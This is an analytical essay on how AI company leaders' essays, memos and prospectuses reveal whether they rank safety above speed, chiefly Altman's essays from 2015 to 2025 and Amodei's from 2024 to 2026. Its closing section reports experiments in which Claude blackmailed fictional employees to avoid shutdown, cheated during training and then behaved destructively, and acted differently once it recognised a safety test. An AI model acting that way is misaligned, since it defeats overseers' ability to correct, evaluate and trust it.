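# AI chief executives' essays and memos as evidence of how their companies rank safety

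## What these texts are and how they can be evidence

Since the mid-2010s, the chief executives of the leading artificial intelligence companies have published essays about what the technology they are building could do for medicine and economic growth, how soon it will arrive, and how it could go badly wrong. Journalists and court cases have also made some of their internal messages public. Employees, investors and regulators read these texts partly for the predictions and partly to learn what the leaders would give up for safety, which no company reports in its accounts.

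Three executives wrote the best known of these texts. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its structure still includes a nonprofit foundation. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI until he, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), the seven wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock lower for that reason. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook and runs its parent company, Meta, where he controls most of the shareholder votes.

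All three companies are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models, as are Google DeepMind and xAI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite writings by all three men to show that American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The most ambitious version of that aim is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Many of the gravest warnings are that a company might build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Safety is broader than alignment because it also covers people misusing a system that works as intended.

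### Kinds of text

An executive publishes a personal essay under his own name, often on his own website. He picks the subject and can leave out whatever is awkward. The essay binds the company only loosely, because nobody at OpenAI, for example, has to treat a sentence on Altman's blog as policy.

A company post represents the organisation, and several departments may have contributed to it. The law sometimes affects the wording too. When Anthropic announced that it had filed draft papers for a stock market listing, it published the post under a securities rule and included the standard notice that it was not offering shares for sale.

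Staff must act on what a leader tells them, and they can compare it with what they see at work. This gives the leader some reason to be accurate. For example, a memo telling engineers which project to drop is useless if it misleads them. But a leader also wants to keep staff from quitting, and a speech about the company's values serves that purpose whether or not it is true.

A leaked memo is written for insiders, but it may not be candid. The head of a company with thousands of employees knows that a memo to all of them may reach a reporter, and may write it with that in mind. A leaked memo may also be unrepresentative, since whoever leaked it chose it over duller ones.

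Anthropic's listing in the autumn of 2026 produced another kind of text, the prospectus, in which a company tells investors what could go wrong. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) pointed out that the warnings are there because securities law requires them. One warning was that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

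Two readers had nearly opposite impressions of that prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. They can both be right, because Mills was comparing the prospectus with those of other technology companies, while Mowshowitz was writing for people who already knew what Anthropic usually says. How alarming a text seems depends a lot on what the reader compares it with, so it makes sense to compare each text first with others written for the same audience.

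### What it means to rank safety

Suppose a company could release a new model now, but its testers want another month and a rival will launch next week. Ranking safety above speed means delaying the launch in cases like this one. An author's stated ranking is the order in which he says benefits, speed and safety take priority when they conflict. A company's revealed priority is the order that its choices imply.

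Neither has much to do with how often safety comes up. Mills reported that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. The second longest in that comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing firm that few people see as a danger to humanity. Word counts like these probably reflect lawyers' caution as much as anything else.

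Many texts contain no ranking. An author can write at length about danger and then argue that moving fast is the safe course, because a careful company needs to be at the front to have any influence. That may be true, but this argument treats speed and safety as compatible, so it does not show which the company would choose if they conflicted.

Other rankings are conditional. A company that promises to slow down if its competitors do may never have to slow down. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as this kind of commitment. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but the rest of its plan for slowing development depends on the whole industry taking part.

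### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when it is about as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. Such statements can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If Sally would be bored in an easy job when able and miserable in a hard one when not, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can simply ask her. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

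Most real situations fall between the two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of these cases. Suppose Sally's true ability is t and she wants the employer to believe it is slightly higher, t + b. The employer can't rely on precise claims, because if the employer subtracts a fixed amount from whatever she says, she just adds that amount back on. But rough claims can still be credible. If the employer recognises only a few broad bands of ability, claiming the next band up may be a bigger exaggeration than Sally wants, since it could land her in a job she cannot do, so she names the right band. The larger b is, the fewer bands she can credibly distinguish, until at some point there is only one and her words carry no information.

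A lab leader writing about safety is somewhere in this middle ground. Nearly every leader would like the public, regulators and safety-minded recruits to think he is careful, which looks like Sally's second case. But exaggerated warnings may also hurt his company by frightening customers or inviting regulation it does not want. Critics who call the warnings marketing think this harm is small, or even that the warnings help the company on balance. On Crawford and Sobel's account, such essays should be more reliable on broad matters, such as whether the author takes a danger seriously at all, than on fine ones, such as how large he thinks it is.

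Being caught in a lie also has consequences. Economists often model speakers as either free to say anything or unable to lie, and Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a range. In between, where lying is possible but carries some penalty, everyone overstates and sensible listeners discount the claims. Farrell and Rabin recommend asking "Why would she want me to think that?" of any such statement, which is a good question to ask of an executive's essay.

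### Costly signals

Actions may be informative even when statements are not. A costly signal is an act or commitment that would burden an insincere author more than a sincere one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea, and its example shows why the signal depends on that difference.

Spence imagines workers worth either 1 or 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, less productive workers don't get the education because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1 in pay, while more productive workers get it because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers correctly, even though education in this model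 teaches them nothing. If education cost both groups the same, however much that was, they would make the same choice and the employer still couldn't tell them apart.

Spence's idea is usable for AI companies because he counts psychological costs as well as money. A three-month delay may cost two labs the same revenue, but it is harder on the leader who cares more about being first.

In a 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this thinking to AI and described four ways for a signal to carry a cost:

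- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs are paid up front but can be earned back, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

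The first of these matters most for essays, because it means that a text can be more than cheap talk. A promise to publish a particular test result by a particular date constrains a company at least a little, whereas "We care deeply about safety" does not. Companies also give evidence without promising anything. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes stated commitments from "natural" signals, which organisations give off through their ordinary activities.

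 Hiring, budgets and release dates all belong in that category, and nobody has to extract a pledge to observe them.

Even a convincing signal can become outdated. Patell and Guest, who write about governments, give two reasons that also apply to companies. First, the people in charge can change, or change their minds, so a signal that was honest when they sent it may no longer describe them. Second, the potential reward can grow. A company might accept a delay that costs it a few weeks of sales but refuse one that would lose it the lead in building superintelligence.

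### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the two sorts of evidence can differ. In a group of 200 lab leaders, 100 would put safety first in a real conflict with speed, and 100 would put speed first. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these leaders should think there is a 50% chance that the leader would put safety first.

Now suppose that 95 of the safety-first leaders and 80 of the speed-first ones would write an essay warning about AI. Safety-first leaders would write 95 of those 175 essays, so reading one raises the reader's estimate that the leader puts safety first from 50% to only about 54%. Suppose also that 60 of the safety-first leaders and 10 of the speed-first ones would accept a costly delay. Of the 70 who delay, 60 put safety first, so seeing a delay raises the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

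| What the reader observes | Safety-first leaders (of 100) | Speed-first leaders (of 100) | Chance that the leader puts safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a warning essay | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| Writes no warning essay | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Refuses a costly delay | 40 | 90 | 31% |

To update, the reader multiplies the starting odds by the ratio between the two groups, which is about 1.2 to 1 for the essay (95 to 80) and 6 to 1 for the delay (60 to 10). A more sceptical reader who starts at 20% would end at about 23% after the essay or 60% after the delay.

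With these numbers, a warning essay is weak evidence of good priorities, but the lack of one (the second row) is fairly strong evidence against them, because nearly every safety-first leader would have written one. Further essays by the same person add very little, because a leader who has written one warning will probably write another, whatever his priorities. Treating five essays as independent would wrongly raise the reader's estimate to 70%.

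The figure for the delay is also fragile, because it assumes that only 10 in 100 speed-first leaders would wait. CSET read Anthropic's early decision to hold Claude back until another company had released a similar product as a costly signal. (Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.) But companies also delay products because they are unfinished or short of computing power. If 40 in 100 speed-first leaders would have waited for reasons like these, the same delay would bring the reader's estimate only to 60%.

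### Six questions to ask of each text

Nobody knows the true percentages for real executives, but a reader can look for features that would make a text harder for a speed-first leader to write. Six questions cover most of these features.

1. Which risk is named? Job losses, misuse by terrorists and loss of control over AI call for different precautions, and a company may be strict about one and relaxed about another.
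2. What order or condition is stated? The author may say that safety comes before speed, or only that it does so if rivals or governments act too.
3. What would make the author stop? A test result or a level of capability is an answer. "If it becomes too dangerous" leaves the decision for later.
4. What cost is accepted? Lost revenue, a later launch and a smaller share of computing power for new products all count. A cost that falls only on competitors does not.
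5. Who can check it, and by when? Without a date, a promise can stay unfulfilled for years without anyone having broken it.
6. What was the company selling, raising or launching at the time? Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the two labs' agreement in September 2026 as a rare moment. Both also had lawyers at work on stock market listings that month, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The timing doesn't make either company insincere, but it does tell a reader who else was listening.

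At the Nasdaq opening bell on 19 November 2026, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control, ABC News reported. He made the risk clear enough, and he put confidence in safety ahead of training and deployment. He attached no condition about rivals, although Mowshowitz had found one in the prospectus a few weeks earlier. The prospectus probably deserves more weight on that point, since investors can sue over a misleading one.

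The pledge is less specific on the other questions. Amodei gave no test result that would halt training, and no date. The cost could in principle be huge, but he put no figure on it. In an interview the same day, he compared the company to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and chooses 90 for safety, which is still 50% faster than before. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That finding does not by itself show that Amodei broke his word, but it does show how much acceleration a promise to pace can allow. The company was selling shares in itself, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

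## Sam Altman's essays from 2015 to "The Gentle Singularity"

Sam Altman was writing about superhuman AI before he had a company trying to build it, so readers can follow his stated ranking of safety through ten years of essays. In 2015 he asked governments to regulate the technology because it might kill everyone. By June 2025 he was calling OpenAI a superintelligence research company, and he wanted superintelligence to be cheap and widely available once somebody had solved alignment.

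### The 2015 posts

Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young start-ups, when he published two blog posts on "machine intelligence". In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the superhuman kind "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a powerful enough program might wipe people out in pursuit of some unrelated aim, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. His reasons were that learning programs often optimise what they are given in ways that nobody predicted, and that most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He added that progress might look slow for years and then become very hard to control.

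In the second post, Altman wanted every government to regulate superhuman AI, and he wanted America to create a new agency for it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. Altman thought AI might solve many of humanity's serious problems, but said this was "not the default case". A user of the forum LessWrong later reprinted both posts as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, surprised that so few people had read them.

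In these posts Altman puts safety above speed, though by less than his language suggests. He asked for rules with "minimal drag on innovation" and expected American companies to keep their lead despite them. He had no AI company yet, so the rules would mostly have burdened other people. He also didn't treat the danger as a reason to stay out of AI, and he co-founded OpenAI before the year was over. At a conference earlier that year, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* later repeated the remark.

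In December 2015, Altman was already making an early form of the argument for spreading AI widely. He said that many AIs would probably restrain the occasional bad actor, as decent people collectively do now, and that a single AI far ahead of all the others would be more dangerous. In *Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's site, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that people were discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave.

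### Outside review and slower growth, 2023

OpenAI published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, less than three months after releasing ChatGPT. In it, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

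Altman wanted independent audits before labs like his released new systems, and public standards for when a lab should halt a training run or withdraw a model. At some point, he added, it might be important for outsiders to review a system before training even started, and for the leading labs to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. (Takeoff is the period in which AI improves very quickly because it is helping to build better AI.)

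This is a fuller ranking than the one in 2015. Altman ruled out stopping forever, partly because the benefits were too great, but he accepted slowing down at "critical junctures" if the labs coordinated. The timing is vague. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret its past drilling and has no plans to stop, yet promises to do an amazing job at some indefinite later date. He suggested that even an honest company of that kind might keep waiting for a final proof of danger that never comes.

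The essay did describe two arrangements that could cost OpenAI's investors money. OpenAI had capped their returns, and the nonprofit that governed it could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Such terms constrain a company much more than a promise to be careful does, but only while they last. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

Three months after the February essay, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The company's blog had not used the word "superintelligence" from 2015 to 2022, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023). The three founders suggested that the labs might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites,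 to inspect any project above a certain threshold. They exempted weaker models and thought the risks of the systems then in use were similar to those of other internet technologies. They argued that stopping development altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

If adopted, these rules would have burdened OpenAI very little in 2023 and possibly a great deal later. When legislators did propose rules, OpenAI mostly resisted. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, an April 2026 Platformer column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, lists several cases. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for frontier labs, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from some liability for serious harm. That record suggests little enthusiasm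 for outside oversight, although a company can want an international inspectorate and still dislike a particular state's bill.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman's plans to expand the supply of AI chips contradicted the February essay. A large stock of chips lets capabilities jump suddenly when somebody finds a better method, which is the opposite of a slow takeoff. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, had reviewed drafts of the February essay. Lovely knew of no single cause for the firing but expected that the chip plans had added to the tension.

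### A lean towards empowerment

In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), Altman forecast "massive prosperity" and wrote that superintelligence could arrive within "a few thousand days". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that he did not address the fear that it might turn on its creators. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly closing an investment round of around $6 billion.

He was more open about the trade-off in *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he wrote that OpenAI had to balance safety against individual empowerment and should move towards empowerment as AGI came closer. He thought the other likely path was authoritarian governments using AI to control their people.

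In 2023 Altman wrote that OpenAI was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI. Two years later he treated the approach of AGI as a reason to give users more freedom, which is close to a reversal. But he still expected some unpopular safety limits, and he had already favoured wide discretion for users in 2023, so his direction changed more than his principles did.

Altman had also settled on the view, set out in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, let society adapt and learn from experience. This view has some merit, since millions of users will find faults that a testing team misses. But an author who holds it will see releasing products and making them safe as largely the same activity, so he has little reason to say which would come first in a conflict. Gradual release also works best for mistakes that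 people can survive and correct, whereas in 2015 Altman feared a mistake that would happen only once.

### Takeoff and abundance

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025. "Singularity" is an old name for the point at which technology advances too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. Altman opened the essay by announcing that humanity had passed the "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing returns, and that "the takeoff has started".

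His reasoning relied on self-reinforcing processes. Researchers were using AI to do AI research, and if that let them finish ten years of work in one year, or one month, the next systems would arrive much sooner. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Revenue from AI was also paying for more data centres, and robots might eventually build other robots.

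As evidence, Altman wrote that scientists were already reporting being two or three times more productive because of AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply that their wages should then have doubled or tripled. Hanson's reply doesn't refute the scientists' reports, because wages can lag output by years, but people's reports of their own productivity are fairly weak evidence for such a large claim.

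Altman had wanted labs to slow down together at critical junctures, and the start of takeoff, if it really had begun, would seem to be one. He proposed no such slowdown in 2025. He expected progress to keep accelerating and ended by wishing that "we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

The benefits he promised depend on abundant intelligence and energy. He argued that a lack of ideas, and of the energy to carry them out, has long limited human progress. As machines take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. With plenty of intelligence and energy, "and good governance", people could in theory have anything else. His figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query was close to the research group Epoch's estimate of 0.3. He conceded that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but said the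 world would be getting richer so fast that it could consider policies it could never afford before.

Mowshowitz objected to Altman's confidence that people can adapt to almost anything, not to his claims about wealth. He argued that people adapted to earlier technologies because those were tools, and that nobody adapts to being killed or to competing with something far more capable. Altman's argument also depends heavily on good governance, which he mentions only in brackets. Fortune (2026) reported that as of March 2026 Altman was still speaking of a society that had learned over centuries to manage scarcity and must now quickly learn to manage abundance.

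### Alignment first, then cheap superintelligence

Near the end of the essay Altman set out what he thought the best path forward might be:

1. Solve the alignment problem, so that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term.
2. Then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

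The order could be a condition, meaning that nobody distributes superintelligence until alignment is solved, or just the sequence in which Altman expected things to happen. Suppose that in 2028 a lab has a superintelligent system, its researchers are 90% sure that it is aligned, and a rival is about to release its own. If the order is a condition, the lab has to wait, because 90% is far short of a robust guarantee. If it is only a sequence, the lab might decide that alignment is solved well enough to move on.

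The phrase "robustly guarantee" supports the stricter reading, as does Altman's remark just before the list that "we do need to solve the safety issues". On balance, though, the list reads more like a sequence. Altman named no test for the guarantee and nobody to judge it, and he did not discuss what should happen if capabilities arrived first. His belief in gradual release is also hard to reconcile with the order, because on that view OpenAI learns how to make systems safe partly by distributing them.

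Even on the strict reading, Altman put alignment before the spread of superintelligence but set no condition for building it. A badly misaligned system could be dangerous while still in the lab, which is presumably why in 2015 he had wanted special rules for the first one.

Altman gives only one reason not to release superintelligence widely, a failure to solve alignment first, and the company that would have to admit that failure hopes to sell the technology. He did want society to set "broad bounds" on what users could do with a superintelligence, but he did not suggest that society might decide against releasing it. Withdrawing it would be very hard once billions of people depended on it.

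### Critics and sympathisers

Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay and summarised its alignment plan as "solve the alignment problem". He thought Altman had assumed the hard part was done and written mostly about how pleasant life would be afterwards, which was the easy part. He also thought the plan's two steps conflicted, because individual users cannot have much freedom if AI systems all act on what people collectively want. Altman did not explain who would decide between the two.

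Others objected to Altman's example of misalignment, social media feeds that serve people's short-term wants at the expense of their long-term ones. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was more worried that nobody would be able to align a superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, thought Altman had described the right target but was wildly optimistic about reaching it.

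Altman chose to leave a research plan out of this short personal essay. He had room for one, since *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with his co-founders, is less than half as long and still covers inspections, audits and a limit on growth.

James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster growth, had a kinder explanation. His *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in Faster, Please!, presents the essay as an attempt to calm people by describing radical change as gradual and manageable. Anxiety about AI was mounting. Amodei had recently warned of mass unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis was sympathetic to Altman's message, but noted that Altman was not disinterested and that economic data and markets showed no sign of such a short timeline.

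If this is right, the essay's omission of catastrophe is weaker evidence of what Altman believed. In 2015 he was writing for people who were not yet afraid and, in his view, should have been, but ten years later many readers already were. Still, an essay written to reassure would probably look much the same whether or not its author thought the danger had passed. It did not reassure everyone. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and mocked it for treating AI as "all upside", which is a little unfair because Altman had mentioned lost jobs and misalignment.

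### How the forecasts turned out

Altman wrote that agents that could do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, that systems able to figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

Half of 2025 had already passed when Altman made the first of these forecasts, so it was closer to a report. The forecast for 2026 had come true by April, when Anthropic's Mythos model was finding new vulnerabilities in decades-old open-source software. Platformer took this as a sign that the chief executives had been honest about new risks, and the case got stronger over the rest of the year. The forecast about robots runs to the end of 2027, but it can hardly fail, because "may" allows for either result and factory robots have done physical tasks for decades.

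Altman's other predictions are harder to score. He expected "idea guys", people with a plan for a product but no technical skill, to get their chance. When he made a similar claim in 2026, The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* compared it with the number of new businesses. Americans filed more than three million business applications in the first half of that year, the most for those months since records began in 2005. But the boom started during the pandemic, before chatbots were very useful, so the record number does not show that AI caused it. Altman's "few thousand days" to superintelligence is even more open to interpretation. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler calculated that 3,000 days would end in December 2032 and that a generous reading could extend the deadline to 2052.

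Altman has predicted near-term capabilities well, which is a reason to take him seriously about the speed of progress, but not to expect that anyone will solve alignment in time. He gave dates for the capabilities but none for the alignment guarantee that was supposed to come before wide release.

### The six questions, 2015 to 2025

| Question | "Machine intelligence" (2015) | "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023) | "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) |
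|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk? | Extinction; misuse | Misuse, accidents, misaligned superintelligence, autocracy | Misalignment, lost jobs, concentrated control |
| What order or condition? | Survival before innovation | Slow down at critical junctures, if labs coordinate | Alignment, then wide access |
| What would make him stop? | No human approval for the next round of self-improvement | Harms of release outweighing benefits; standards still to be written | Nothing stated |
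| What cost? | Some drag on innovation, mostly for others | Capped returns; more caution than many users would like | None stated |
| Who can check, and when? | A new government agency; no date | Independent auditors; details due later in 2023 | Nobody named; no date |
| What was he selling? | Nothing in AI yet | ChatGPT, under three months old | AI models, one of them just cut in price by 80% |

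Altman gave his most specific answers on stopping, cost and checking in 2023, and had mostly dropped them by 2025. His vocabulary also changed, and the words "risk", "threat", "existential" and "regulation" do not appear in "The Gentle Singularity".

Altman has not explained the change in these essays. He may have come to see the danger as smaller after years of working with models that mostly followed instructions. He may never have had much in common with the people who worry about it most. In 2026 he told *The New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not fit with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A critic at Disconnect argued more cynically that talk of runaway machines had helped OpenAI influence regulators, and that Altman changed his story once the threat of regulation eased. The essays alone cannot show which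 explanation is right, because Altman could have written roughly the same texts in each case.

OpenAI's actions after June 2025 are a little more informative. In September, Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) every week. He acknowledged that this would take years, and some of the capacity would serve users rather than train models. Still, this goal is very different from asking the leading labs to limit the growth of their computing power.

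A week later OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos, less than four months after Altman had used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI. He admitted to "some trepidation" and said OpenAI would make significant changes if most users, looking back over six months, did not feel that Sora had made their lives better. If those changes failed, it would discontinue the app. This is a more definite stopping rule than any he had written for superintelligence, though he did not say who would ask the users.

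## Dario Amodei on benefits and on risks, October 2024 to June 2026

Altman's essays grew calmer over ten years, and it is hard to tell whether his beliefs changed or only his audience. Dario Amodei's essays are easier to compare. In twenty months he published one long essay about the benefits of AI, one about its dangers and one about policy, and he stated his aim in each. Their mood varies enormously, but his ranking of speed and safety changes much less.

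### An essay about benefits

Amodei opened *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by explaining why he had written so little about AI's benefits. He thought market forces would deliver many of them whatever he wrote, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also worried that an AI company praising AI would sound like a propagandist, disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets, and thought a science-fiction tone made people take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he believed people need hope as well as fear.

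A reader can't infer much from how often Amodei mentions danger. By his own account, he concentrated on risks partly because he could do more about them than about the benefits, and he expected a very good future if people dealt with the risks.

He avoided the term AGI, which he found imprecise and full of hype, and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. Amodei defined it as a system, probably similar to today's language models, with these properties:

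- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.
- It can do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can do.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- It runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

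His summary was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer.

Amodei didn't expect such a country to transform the world in days. Extra intelligence doesn't help a project that is waiting for something else, such as cell growth, missing data or a change in the law, just as extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Some systems are also too chaotic to predict, however clever the forecaster.

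Amodei's best-known forecast is that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they often make them late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. This suggested to him that talent is the bottleneck, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

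Amodei admitted that the tenfold figure is a guess, but he set out the steps behind it, so a biologist who disagrees can say which step is wrong. Altman's promises of abundance are harder to check this way.

Amodei was less confident about poverty, and he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

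This is the only place in the essay where Amodei came close to ranking speed, and he ranked it high. Elsewhere he mostly assumed that AI would be aligned and left misalignment for discussions of risk. In a footnote, he wrote that the pace he was describing was probably close to the most that society could absorb "without extreme turbulence", but he did not suggest holding AI to that pace.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

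The MIT physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month with *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which treats "scaling quickly" as a polite term for racing to build AGI. He argued that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides lose if either finishes. He therefore called it a suicide race, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He also argued that if America races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

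Tegmark wanted countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, systems that people can control and use for specific goals. He thought these could provide nearly all the benefits that excite people today. AGI developers would have to quantify the risk for regulators, as nuclear engineers do when they show that the chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. He expected China to adopt similar standards out of self-interest, to stop its companies from deploying something that nobody could control.

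Some invented numbers show where the two men disagree. Suppose racing carries a 30% chance of losing control of AI and, if that doesn't happen, a 10% chance that an autocracy comes to dominate the world, while a careful pace changes those chances to 10% and 40%. Racing then ends badly 37% of the time and a careful pace 46%, so racing is better. But if racing carried a 60% chance of losing control, it would end badly 64% of the time, and a careful pace would be much better. This treats the two disasters as equally bad, although human extinction is presumably worse. Tegmark thought it highly unlikely that researchers would solve the control problem in time, so he would choose the higher figure. He would also dispute the 40%, because he believed China had its own reasons to be careful.

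### Five risks and the defences against them

Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to "jolt people awake". He published the essay, which is about 20,000 words long, on 26 January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. He repeated his definition of powerful AI and said that such AI might be only one or two years away. He then named five things a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in around 2027.

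| Class of risk | What might go wrong | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems develop dangerous aims of their own and overpower humanity | Training models to have a good character; interpretability; monitoring; transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist or disturbed loner gets expert help with a biological weapon | Filters on models' answers; transparency laws, then targeted ones; vaccines and other biological defences |
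| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for repression or conquest | No chips for China; AI for democracies' armed forces, within strict limits; scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment; fortunes large enough to control politics | Better data; efforts by employers to avoid layoffs; philanthropy; progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Reckless changes to human biology; addiction to AI; loss of purpose | Help from trustworthy AI in anticipating problems |

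Interpretability research, the subject of an earlier essay by Amodei, explains a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Amodei valued it because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's models could recognise some of its safety tests, and when researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it no longer treated a test as one, the model behaved worse.

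Amodei argued that autonomy risks were real but not inevitable. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat during training but left it opportunities to cheat. After it did, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the training.

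Amodei used "doomerism" to mean the belief that disaster is inevitable, and more broadly thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He blamed some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without enough evidence, and he thought this had made a backlash certain. Pessimists often argue that power helps with almost any goal, so AI trained on many goals will learn to seek it. Amodei replied that this assumes a system with a single narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

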